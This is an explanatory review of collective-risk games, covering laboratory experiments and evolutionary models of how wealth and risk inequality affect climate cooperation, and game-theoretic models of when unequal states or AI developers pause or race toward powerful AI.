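# Inequality in collective-risk games: from rich and poor countries to unequal AI powers

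## The collective-risk game and how unequal groups play it

A collective-risk game is a simple model of a group that faces a shared danger. The members avert the danger if their payments add up to a fixed target. If they fall short, they may all lose whatever they have left. Meeting the target protects every member, including those who paid nothing, so each would rather the others paid. Researchers use the game to study how people cooperate against threats such as climate change and pandemics, usually by having volunteers play it for real money. In 2014 Vítor Vasconcelos and colleagues used the game to build a mathematical model of rich and poor countries.

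Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in a 2008 laboratory experiment. They put players in groups of six and gave each player €40 to start with, called the endowment. In each of ten rounds, every player chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The target was €120, half of the group's total endowment. If the group reached it, its members kept whatever they had not paid in. If the group missed it, they lost that remainder with a probability, called the risk, of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports that most groups missed the target, and that even at 90% risk only about half reached it.

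### What a player stands to gain

Suppose the six players care only about the money they can expect to take home. If all of them pay €20, the group meets the target exactly and each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each has €40 but risks losing it all, and so takes home an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So at 90% risk everyone is far better off meeting the target, at 50% it makes no difference on average, and at 10% the group does best on average by paying nothing.

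Universal free riding, where nobody pays, is an equilibrium at all three levels of risk, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. A lone contributor can put in at most €40 over the ten rounds, far short of the €120 needed, and would lose the money.

At high risk, exact success is an equilibrium as well. Take a player at 90% risk whose five partners pay €20 each. Paying the last €20 leaves this player €20 for certain. Holding back even €2 sinks the whole effort, and a player who is going to sink it does best to pay nothing at all, which is worth €4. In general, a player with endowment *e* who faces risk *p* does at least as well by paying a total of *c* to complete the target as by paying nothing, provided that

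*e* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)*e*, which is the same as *c* ≤ *pe*.

It is therefore worth paying at most a share of the endowment equal to the risk: €36 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. Six players who each paid that maximum would raise €216, €120 or €24. Self-interest is easily enough to reach the target at 90% risk, only just enough at 50%, and far from enough at 10%.

This has two consequences for unequal groups. First, any division of the €120 in which nobody exceeds their limit is an equilibrium, so self-interested players have a reason to raise the money, but self-interest doesn't determine how much each should pay. Second, each player's limit changes during play. Money already paid can't be recovered, so a player who has paid *s* has only *e* − *s* left to gamble with and will find it worth paying up to *p*(*e* − *s*) more. Players can therefore end up paying more in total than they would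 have agreed to at the start.

The collective-risk game differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so joint defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. In a collective-risk game with high risk, a player does best by paying if the others will pay enough, and by keeping the money if they won't. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* uses the same term.

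The label holds only while players know where the target is. In the experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided disaster. When its location was uncertain, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed, because an extra euro slightly lowers everyone's chance of disaster while the contributor bears the whole cost. A small amount of uncertainty is enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which 80% of groups avoided disaster when the threshold was exactly 150 tokens. When players knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, 40% did, and when the range was 140 to 160, none did.

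### Unequal endowments

Players can be unequal in their endowments, in their exposure to the loss (the risk they face, or the share of their money they would lose), and in how much they are able to contribute. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model with separate terms for wealth, risk and the share lost. Experimenters have often changed two of these at once, which makes their results harder to interpret.

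The best-known experiment on wealth is by Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. In Magdeburg, 240 students played the game in 40 groups of six, at 50% risk. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it paid €2 a round from each player's money into the account. In the unequal groups, it paid €4 a round from each of three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, leaving the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40. Every group therefore had €36 in the account at the start of the fourth round. In half of the groups, players could also make non-binding announcements, twice during the game, of how much they intended to pay.

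Without these pledges, 5 of 10 equal groups and 2 of 10 unequal groups reached the target. With pledges, 7 equal groups and 6 unequal groups did. The first comparison is the usual evidence that inequality makes groups less likely to succeed, but the difference is only three groups. A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.35, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

If everyone paid €2 in each round after the forced ones, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14, which is exactly what the poor could expect from paying nothing more. The poor therefore had no reason to accept an even split from then on. In groups that succeeded, the rich paid more in the later rounds, until rich and poor players had each put in about €20 over the whole game. In groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The groups already differed in the first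 free round, when rich players paid €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that went on to fail. Among the poor, 90% agreed that the rich should pay more from that point, compared with 62% of the rich. Hurlstone and colleagues interpret the pledges as a way to escape the pattern set by the forced rounds, because the rich could now signal that they would compensate the poor. The results fit that interpretation, although two groups escaped the pattern without pledges.

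Later experiments have not settled whether unequal wealth lowers group success, the share of groups that meet the target. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) found that it did, but Brown and Kroll (2017) found that it did not, whether the risk was fixed or depended on how much the group had paid. *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) reports both sets of figures and adds the largest comparison of the different kinds of inequality, with 510 students in 85 groups. Players in groups with equal wealth had €40 each, and those in groups with unequal wealth had €48 or €32.

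| Experiment | Group success, equal endowments | Group success, unequal endowments |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no pledges | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with pledges | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk depends on contributions | 25% | 55% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |
| Vicens and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

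The disagreement may come from how the inequality arose. In Magdeburg the poor were poor because they had already paid €12 towards the common good while the rich had paid nothing, so they had a grievance as well as less money. In the 2019 experiment the players started with different sums, and the three richer players in successful groups contributed 61% of the money, almost exactly their 60% share of the group's wealth. The size of the wealth gap does not explain the disagreement, since the rich had about one and a half times as much as the poor both in Magdeburg and in the experiment by Waichman and colleagues.

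In another experiment, unequal groups succeeded as often as equal ones, but their poorer members gave a larger share of their money. Vicens and colleagues ran the games at a fair in Barcelona in December 2015, with 324 visitors aged 11 to 73. The risk was 90%. In the unequal groups, the six players had €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. Every group reached the target, so the experiment cannot show whether inequality would have hurt under harder conditions. The poorest players gave about 71% of their endowment and the richest about 47%. In the unequal groups, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.35 over the game. It would not have changed if everyone had given half. It rose by a similar amount, 0.18, in the equal groups, because some players were more generous than others. Two thirds of the participants agreed that contributions should be proportional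 to wealth. Among players with €60, those who firmly agreed gave less per round (€2.60) than those who did not (€3.05).

*When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) also found that the poor gave a larger share of their money than the rich, 62.3% compared with 47.6%, at 50% risk. The study put 240 people recruited online into 60 groups of four, each with two players who had £20, two who had £10, and a target of £30. Wealth was assigned by lottery, by score in an arithmetic task, or by one of the two without players knowing which. Between 75% and 90% of groups succeeded across these three conditions, and the differences could be due to chance. Before play, the researchers asked everyone what a fair total contribution would be for each class. The average answers were 40.4% of their money for the poor and 37.5% for the rich. Groups that gave these amounts would have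 missed the target, which was half of the group's money.

The poor made up most of the shortfall. In successful groups they gave 67.8% of their endowment, against 40.0% in failing groups, while the rich gave 49.4% and 40.6%. The difference is smaller in pounds (£2.78 more from each poor player and £1.76 more from each rich one), but it is still the opposite of Magdeburg, where success depended on the rich. Poor players in successful groups kept about £3.20 of their £10, less than the £5 they could have expected if nobody had paid anything. The moving limit helps to explain why they gave so much. A poor player who has already paid £5 has £5 left, worth £2.50 on average in the lottery, and so gains by paying up to another £2.50 if that completes the target. Every group in this experiment was unequal, so it doesn't measure how inequality affected success.

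Rich players can also make up for missing contributions by the poor. In a 2011 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Vicens and colleagues review, they did so when the group also had an intermediate target to meet.

### Unequal exposure to the loss

In theory this kind of inequality should do more damage, because a player who stands to lose less has less reason to contribute. Waichman and colleagues tested it alone and together with unequal wealth. In their game, if a group missed the target, there was a two-thirds chance that every player would lose 75% of their remaining money. One version gave all six players €40 but changed the losses to 60% for three players and 90% for the other three. In another, the players with €48 would lose 60% and those with €32 would lose 90%, which is roughly how many researchers picture rich and poor countries under climate change.

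Equal groups did worst, at 38%, although the researchers had expected them to do best and the doubly unequal groups to do worst. Groups unequal only in exposure reached 67%, and the doubly unequal groups 59%. Only the gap between 38% and 67% came near statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the safe conclusion is that inequality did no harm here, with weak evidence that it helped.

The doubly unequal result is more surprising. When the loss takes only a share *q* of what is left, the most a player should pay becomes *pqe*. This is ⅔ × 0.6 × €48 = €19.20 for the rich and ⅔ × 0.9 × €32 = €19.20 for the poor. Six players paying that much would raise €115.20, just short of the €120 target, so for people who care only about expected money, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay. Yet more than half of the groups succeeded, and in those the rich paid 60% of the total, or about €25 each, well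 over their €19.20 limit. Risk aversion could explain part of this, but the researchers calculated that it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

Waichman and colleagues trace the equal groups' worse results to the last round. About 61% of equal groups could still reach the target then, much the same as in two of the three unequal versions. Only 61% of those equal groups did reach it, compared with 87% to 92% of unequal groups in the same position. The researchers suggest that equal players have one obvious fair share, €20 each, and resent covering for anyone who gives less, whereas unequal players are unsure what the fair share is and forgive small shortfalls more easily. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. The design also contributed to the equal groups' low success rate, because meeting the target was worth no more on average than universal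 free riding. In a pilot with stronger incentives, nearly all groups succeeded, whether equal or unequal.

Burton-Chellew, May and West got the opposite result when they combined the two inequalities. When the poor faced a higher risk than the rich, groups succeeded much less often than equal groups, groups unequal only in wealth, and groups where the rich faced the higher risk. The less exposed rich gave a smaller proportion of their money, and the poor could not make up the difference. In this 2013 game the rich were less likely to suffer a loss at all, while in the 2019 game everyone faced the same probability of loss and the rich would lose a smaller share. Players may find it easier to overlook the second kind of advantage. In the version of the 2019 game with unequal losses and equal endowments, exactly half of the players opened with €2, as in the fully equal groups, and the more exposed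 players ended up contributing 52% of the total and the less exposed 48%. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of advantage directly.

The newest experiment varied the risk while keeping endowments equal. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster* (2025), Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues studied 41 groups of four, in which each player had £10 and the group's target was £24. Two players faced a 50% risk and two a 90% risk. By the earlier rule, the safer pair should have paid no more than £5 each and left the rest to the other two. They paid £5.18 on average and the more exposed pair £5.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success depended on how the risks had been assigned. When a lottery assigned them, 76% of groups reached the target, compared with 40% when scores in an arithmetic task did. Players at both risk levels gave less when they had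 "earned" their position, at least in the early rounds. This experiment, too, had no equal groups for comparison.

Malthouse and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of unequal exposure. Reindl found in 2022 that equally and unequally exposed groups reached the target equally often, but the more exposed players contributed more. The same year, Mahajan and colleagues found that unequal exposure made agreement less likely in a bargaining game, although the safer side did not exploit the other. On this evidence, unequal exposure by itself has not lowered group success in the collective-risk game itself, though it sometimes leads those with more to lose to contribute more. The one reported collapse in group success occurred when the richest players were also the least likely to lose their money.

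### Unequal capacity to contribute

None of these experiments varied the ceiling on what players could pay while keeping their endowment and exposure equal. Capacity varied only as a by-product of wealth and the payment options. In Barcelona, nobody could pay more than €4 a round, so a player with €60 could give at most two thirds of it, while a player with €20 could give everything. In the 2023 experiment by Malthouse and colleagues, the ceiling of £1.50 a round limited rich players to 75% of their endowment, while poor players could spend all of theirs. Choosing the middle option of £0.75 in every round cost a rich player 37.5% of the endowment and a poor player 75%.

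Waichman and colleagues instead set the maximum contribution in proportion to wealth, letting each player pay up to a tenth of their own endowment per round, and theirs was the experiment in which rich and poor paid in proportion to what they had. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to the contribution options. Still, some of the apparent generosity of the poor may come from players of unequal wealth choosing among the same few round amounts. Researchers could measure this effect by varying only the maximum contributions.

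## The 2014 model of rich and poor countries

*Climate policies under wealth inequality* (Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues, 2014) models how countries watch one another and change their policies over decades, whereas laboratory groups play for only ten rounds. The model has a population of rich and poor players who meet repeatedly in small groups and copy others who earn more, so successful behaviour spreads. This method, evolutionary game theory, does not assume that players work out their best choice.

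### Players, groups and the target

*Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation* (Vasconcelos, 2016), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, gives the model's parameters. The population has 200 players, 40 rich and 160 poor. Each rich player has an endowment of 2.5 and each poor player 0.625, so the two classes have the same total endowment. This split reflects the world economy, in which the richest fifth of countries produce about as much as all the others combined.

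Players meet in random groups of six. Contributors pay a tenth of their endowment, so a rich contributor pays 0.25 and a poor one pays 0.0625. The group's target is 0.3, and a group that misses it faces the same kind of risk as in the laboratory game.

To reach the target, a group needs only two rich contributors, or one rich and one poor, who together give 0.3125. Without a rich contributor, it needs five poor ones, because four give only 0.25. About 26% of groups have no rich member and another 40% have one, so if every rich player contributed and no poor player did, only the remaining 34% of groups would succeed.

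### When contributing pays

Contributing costs a tenth of the endowment whatever happens. It benefits the contributor only if it is decisive, meaning that the group would otherwise have missed the target. A contributor therefore earns more on average than a free rider of the same class when

risk × chance of being decisive > 0.1.

At 20% risk, a contribution has to be decisive more than half the time. At 30% risk, a third of the time is enough.

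This condition helps to explain how inequality can raise cooperation. If all 200 players have an endowment of 1 and each contributor gives 0.1, a group needs three contributors. A contribution is then decisive at most 35% of the time, so contributing can benefit a player only if the risk is above about 29%. In the unequal population, a rich player's contribution of 0.25 is decisive whenever the other five group members include one to four poor contributors and no rich contributors. That can happen up to 94% of the time, so contributing can benefit a rich player at a risk of only 11%.

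Poor players are in a weaker position than rich ones. A poor player's contribution of 0.0625 is decisive only if the others have contributed exactly 0.25, which takes one rich contributor or four poor ones. This happens at most 41% of the time, so at 20% risk a poor contributor never earns more than a poor free rider.

### How players copy one another

At each step of the model, one player compares their average payoff with that of another player and may adopt the other's behaviour. The probability of copying is

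1 / (1 + exp[−*β*(other's payoff − own payoff)]),

where *β* sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues set it to 3 for their main results. Two players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. Occasionally, with a probability of 1 in 200, a player picks a behaviour at random instead of copying.

When groups meet the target, a rich contributor keeps 2.25 and a poor free rider keeps 0.625. The difference of 1.625 gives the poor player a 99.2% chance of copying the rich one and becoming a contributor. But a rich free rider keeps 2.5, and a poor player has a 99.6% chance of copying that behaviour. Poor players are very likely to copy rich players whether or not the rich contribute, because the rich earn more in both cases.

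Homophily, the tendency to copy only one's own class, limits these encounters. It runs from 0 to 1, and when a player chooses whom to look at, each member of the other class has a weight of one minus the homophily. With no homophily, a poor player looks at a rich one 20% of the time. At 0.7 this falls to 7%, and at 1 it never happens. Poor players then compare themselves only with other poor players, among whom free riders usually earn slightly more.

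The result therefore depends heavily on players comparing absolute payoffs. If they compared the share of their endowment they had kept, the poor free rider would score 1 and the rich contributor 0.9, and the chance that the free rider copies the contributor would fall from 99.2% to 43%. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this version. It may be more realistic, since a poor country has little reason to think that a rich country's climate policy made it rich.

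### What the model showed

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that, without homophily, the unequal population cooperated more than the equal one. The rich generally contributed more than the poor and often made up for the poor's lower contributions. Strong homophily could make the poor's contributions collapse, and groups then generally succeeded less often than in the equal population.

| Homophily | Group success at 20% risk | Group success at 30% risk |
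|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.1% | 92.0% |
| 0.7 | 8.0% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 21.0% |

These figures are long-run averages, because random changes of behaviour keep the population from settling into a fixed state. Homophily of up to 0.5 did little harm, since the results stayed close to those in the first row.

At 20% risk and without homophily, 57% of the rich and 46% of the poor contributed. At those rates, a rich player's contribution is decisive about 54% of the time, just enough to be worthwhile, while a poor player's is decisive only about 9% of the time. The poor who contribute in this model act against their own material interest. They do so because they copy richer players, whose high earnings don't come from contributing.

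The rich also depend on the poor. If no poor player contributes, a rich player's contribution is decisive at most 41% of the time, which is too rare to make contributing worthwhile at 20% risk. Under full homophily at that risk, the poor stopped contributing and the rich then had no reason to continue, so almost all contributions ended. At 30% risk, contributing is worthwhile for the rich even without the poor, provided about half of the rich already do it. Most of the rich in the model did contribute, but this was not enough in the many groups with fewer than two rich members.

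The copying rule in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model implies that the poor copy the rich more often than the rich copy the poor, since a rich contributor who meets a poor free rider has less than a 1% chance of copying them. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the reverse. The poor influence the rich mainly by making rich contributions decisive.

The ranking in the main comparison (inequality without homophily first, then equality, then inequality with full homophily) held in groups of six and of twelve and at three levels of the target, although larger groups needed a higher risk to succeed. The results depended more on the rich being a minority. In a version with 100 rich and 100 poor players, closer to the even split in the Magdeburg experiment, group success was lower and the rich no longer made up for the poor.

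Every contributor in the model gives exactly a tenth of its endowment, so the model cannot reproduce experiments such as the one by Vicens and colleagues, in which poorer players gave larger shares than richer ones.

### Unconditional contributors

Some countries may keep to a policy whatever the others do. To represent them, Vasconcelos and colleagues made 10% of one class unconditional contributors, who always pay and never copy anyone. They tested this under the worst conditions, 20% risk and full homophily, and raised *β* to 5. Group success was 0.4% without unconditional contributors, 22.3% when four of the 40 rich players were unconditional, and 58.1% when 16 of the 160 poor players were. The four rich and 16 poor players pay the same total, so the amount they contribute cannot explain the difference between the last two results.

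The copying rule may explain this. When a contribution doesn't change the outcome, a poor contributor ends up only 0.0625 behind a poor free rider, who will copy the contributor 42% of the time. A rich contributor ends up 0.25 behind a rich free rider, who will copy the contributor only 22% of the time. A few poor players who always contribute can therefore draw in many other poor players, and their combined contributions make it worthwhile for the rich to contribute too. This advantage again depends on players comparing absolute payoffs. If they compared shares of their endowments, contributors in both classes would appear to fall equally far behind.

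Players who never contribute had the opposite effect and generally lowered group success.

### Risk that falls as groups succeed

The 2014 model keeps the risk fixed however well the population does. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, removed this assumption. They used the same population, endowments and target, but let the risk that players perceive depend on group success:

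risk = (1 − group success)^*σ*.

The risk is 100% if every group fails and zero if every group succeeds. The exponent *σ*, set to 0.5, determines how quickly the risk falls as more groups succeed. Success could then make further success less likely, because players who face less risk have less reason to contribute.

Cooperation nevertheless settled at a high level. Without homophily, about 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor contributed, and group success was 84%. The result depended mainly on how the rich perceived the risk. Group success dropped when their sense of danger faded faster as groups succeeded, but the same change among the poor made little difference.

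Pacheco and Santos describe the risk in this outcome as low, below 10%. But by their formula, the risk at 84% success is the square root of 0.16, or 40%. A risk below 10% would also be hard to reconcile with so much cooperation, since contributing a tenth of one's endowment would then be a loss even for a player certain to be decisive. A 40% risk fits much better. With the reported shares of contributors, a rich player is decisive about 30% of the time, and 0.4 × 0.3 is 0.12, slightly more than the 0.1 required. The revised model thus shows that cooperation can survive when success reduces the risk, but not that it survives when players feel almost safe.

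Homophily was less harmful than in the 2014 model. Group success rose by less than 1% as homophily increased from 0 to 0.5, then fell by 25% as it increased to 1. At full homophily the rich still contributed, but only about a quarter of the poor did. With all 40 rich and 40 of the 160 poor contributing, roughly 65% of groups reach the target. The changing risk limits the collapse. As the poor withdraw, more groups fail and the risk rises, which makes contributing worthwhile again for the rich and some of the poor.

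Unconditional contributors again helped most under full homophily. When 10% of the poor contributed unconditionally, the number of poor contributors rose from about 40 to about 135 of 160. Making 10% of both classes unconditional raised group success by about 40% under full homophily, compared with about 4% without homophily, where most players were already contributing.

Pacheco and Santos also modeled despair by assuming that fear of the risk no longer motivates players to contribute once group success drops below a threshold. Cooperation remained stable without homophily even when the threshold was as high as 60%, but with full homophily it collapsed at a threshold of only 25%.

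A population that starts with no contributors may find it harder to recover than these results suggest. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) modelled players of equal wealth in a game where the cost of contributing and the risk both rise when cooperation is low. Everyone free riding at maximum risk and cost was always a stable outcome, although some starting points led to lasting cooperation.

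The difference is partly due to how many people must already contribute before contributing becomes worthwhile. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, groups of eight need five contributors, and at the highest cost, more than a third of the population must already contribute. In the model by Pacheco and Santos, rich players can bring a group to its target with the help of a single poor contributor. When nearly all groups are failing and the risk is close to 100%, five poor contributors in the whole population are enough to make a rich contribution worthwhile. Random changes in behaviour, which Wang and colleagues' model does not include, will eventually produce those five.

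### Models in which homophily helps

Other climate models disagree about whether contact between rich and poor helps cooperation. Menard, Bury and colleagues (2021), in *When conflicts get heated, so does the planet*, combined a model of rich and poor people's behaviour with one of the Earth's climate. Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2025), in *Disrespect Others, Respect the Climate?*, report that homophily always increased peak warming in that model. They built on the same social equations but replaced the climate model with one of a forest that can die back as temperatures rise, and found that homophily could do harm or good.

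In both models, people choose whether to act against climate change, at a cost to themselves. The warming they perceive makes acting more attractive, and so does social pressure, because people prefer to behave as most others do. Homophily weakens both the social pressure from the other class and the copying between classes. Neither model is strictly a collective-risk game, because neither has a target or an endowment to lose.

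When people saw warming as very costly, contact between the classes led both to act. After 200 simulated years, the forest covered about 80% of its area across a wide range of temperatures, compared with about 50% in most cases under full homophily. When people saw warming as less costly and action had less support, the rich did little, and contact led the poor to follow them. Under full homophily, the rich did not influence the poor, who acted on their own, and in one simulation the forest stabilised at about 45%.

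Wisniewski and colleagues reach a different result from the 2014 model mainly because they assume that the rich lose less from climate change than the poor do. In the 2014 model, both classes face the same risk, but rich players stand to lose four times as much money and their choices decide the outcome more often. In both models, contact between the classes leads the poor to follow the rich, which helps only if the rich are inclined to act.

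The poor are also better able to manage without the rich in the forest model than in the 2014 model. In the forest model, they make up 75% of the population, each person's effort helps a little, and they have their own reasons to act. In the 2014 model, 66% of groups would succeed if all the poor and none of the rich contributed, but at 20% risk every poor player would do better by free riding.

The assumptions that lead Menard and colleagues to disagree with Wisniewski and colleagues are harder to isolate, because the two studies model the environment differently. One is clearly the perceived cost of warming, since Wisniewski and colleagues reproduced the earlier result when they set that cost high.

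Simulations of networks also suggest that groups do better when influential players have a lot at stake. In *Climate Action in a World of Complex Ties*, Galrinho simulated 1,000 players, a few of whom had many more connections than the rest. In one test, half of the players faced a 90% risk and the other half 10%. Practically every group succeeded when the best-connected half faced the higher risk, but when that half faced the lower risk, groups did worse than if everyone had faced 50%. When Galrinho added the 2014 wealth classes, groups did best if the same players had the most money, the most connections and the highest risk. Well-connected players took part in more games and so accumulated higher payoffs, which made others more likely to copy them, whether or not they contributed.

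## When unequal AI rivals pause and when they race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can build a powerful AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. In this model, when the teams know one another's capabilities, the top team takes more care the further ahead it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how much states of unequal capability invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's strength.

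These races resemble a collective-risk game because a disaster would hit everyone, and whoever holds back gives something up, as a contributor does. Unlike the game, they also have a prize for finishing first. Two models from 2026 describe when that prize outweighs the shared danger for the frontrunner (the developer or state that is ahead) and for the laggard (the one behind).

### Racing or pausing as a single choice

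Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work, or to pause. The model has five main quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power and research progress. It is 0 when the states are level.
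- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how easily luck can overturn the lead.
- Racing safety, *s*, is the chance that a state that races and wins keeps control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues set it to 0.85, a judgment they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins always keeps control.
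- The catastrophe cost, *C*, is what both states lose if the winner loses control, measured against the value of a safe win.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, one of the two states always builds it, so σ affects only which one. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−Δ/σ]).

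A state that pauses slows down but can still win. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect on the odds as 0.15 of extra capability (1 − *s*). If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, and each state's odds of winning are the same as if both had raced. Both therefore prefer a joint pause to a joint race at any value of *C*, but one of them may do better still by racing while the other pauses.

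Each state has two thresholds, which are the lowest values of *C* at which it prefers to pause. With *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, they are:

| | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | *W*(1 − exp[−*B*])(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(exp[*B*] − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| Laggard | *W*(1 − exp[−*B*])*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *sW*(exp[*B*] − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

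Comparing *C* with these thresholds gives four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, so each state pauses if it expects the other to. Players in a collective-risk game behave similarly when the risk is high, contributing if they expect others to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, both race.

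### A worked example of the capability gap

Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds but do not tabulate them. We calculated the figures below from their formulas, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Joint pause is an equilibrium from | Joint pause is the only equilibrium from | Frontrunner pauses while laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
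| 0 | 50% | *C* ≈ 1.59 | *C* ≈ 8.86 | never |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* ≈ 2.79 | *C* ≈ 4.31 | never |
| 0.2 | 88% | *C* ≈ 3.56 | *C* ≈ 3.56 | *C* between 1.35 and 3.56 |
| 0.4 | 98% | *C* ≈ 4.09 | *C* ≈ 4.09 | *C* below 4.09 |

If one of two evenly matched states pauses while the other races, the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the racing rival will probably win. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 8.86 times as bad as a safe win is good. When that ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states can sustain a joint pause, but both will race if each expects the other to.

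At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner can reduce the risk much more by itself. Pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%. It therefore pauses once *C* reaches about 1.35, whatever the laggard does. It resembles a rich player in the 2014 climate model, whose contribution often decided whether a group met its target.

The laggard is now the obstacle to a joint pause. If both states pause, it has only a 12% chance of winning, and racing alone would raise that to 38%, so it races when *C* is below about 3.56. Above that value, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, because the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard therefore has no reason to fear that the frontrunner will race.

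In this example, the gap makes a joint pause harder to reach but more secure once reached. A modest lead provides most of the gain in security. The value of *C* that guarantees a joint pause is lowest, at about 3.10, when the gap is about 0.13. It then rises slowly as the gap widens, but never exceeds 4.18.

A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes pausing easier. With *W* = 0.7, the two thresholds at parity fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. With σ = 0.2 instead, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because luck matters more and racing does less to improve the odds of winning. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe adds exactly 0.15 to capability. If racing were just as dangerous but added less capability, states would pause at lower values of *C*.

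Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. These suggest growing concern, but none measures how a government weighs a catastrophe against winning, which is what *C* stands for. The model also has only two players, and in the model the race ends with the first superintelligence, so a defeated state cannot cause a catastrophe later by building its own.

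### When greater danger does not deter

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a high enough *C* always produces a joint pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that a catastrophe that harms both sides equally may deter neither.

In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs *I* and produces a safe AI worth *V* with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

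- for the player who deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other player: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose π is 0.8 and *I* is 1. Each player would rather deploy first than second once *V* exceeds 1.25. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds 3.75 when *D* is 10, or 26.25 when *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region by raising the higher threshold, while the lower one stays at 1.25.

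This result comes from assuming that holding back makes no one safer. Tan assumes the race is already under way, so a player who waits expects the rival to deploy instead, with the same chance of catastrophe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause by one state reduces the danger somewhat, and a pause by both removes it. Their formulas come close to Tan's result only for a player whose restraint barely changes the risk. At a gap of 0.2, for example, a laggard that pauses while the frontrunner races lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 14.6%, and it would pause only if *C* were above 16.4.

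Tan's comparison also leaves out what happens if neither player deploys. Both would get zero, which is more than either expects from deploying in the suicide region. A player who could count on the rival to wait would therefore wait too. Tan's argument explains why rivals who expect to be beaten will race, but it does not rule out a stable joint pause between rivals who can see and respond to each other's moves.

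*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which each company's speed adds to the danger but the company bears only part of the harm. In an illustrative example, three equal companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

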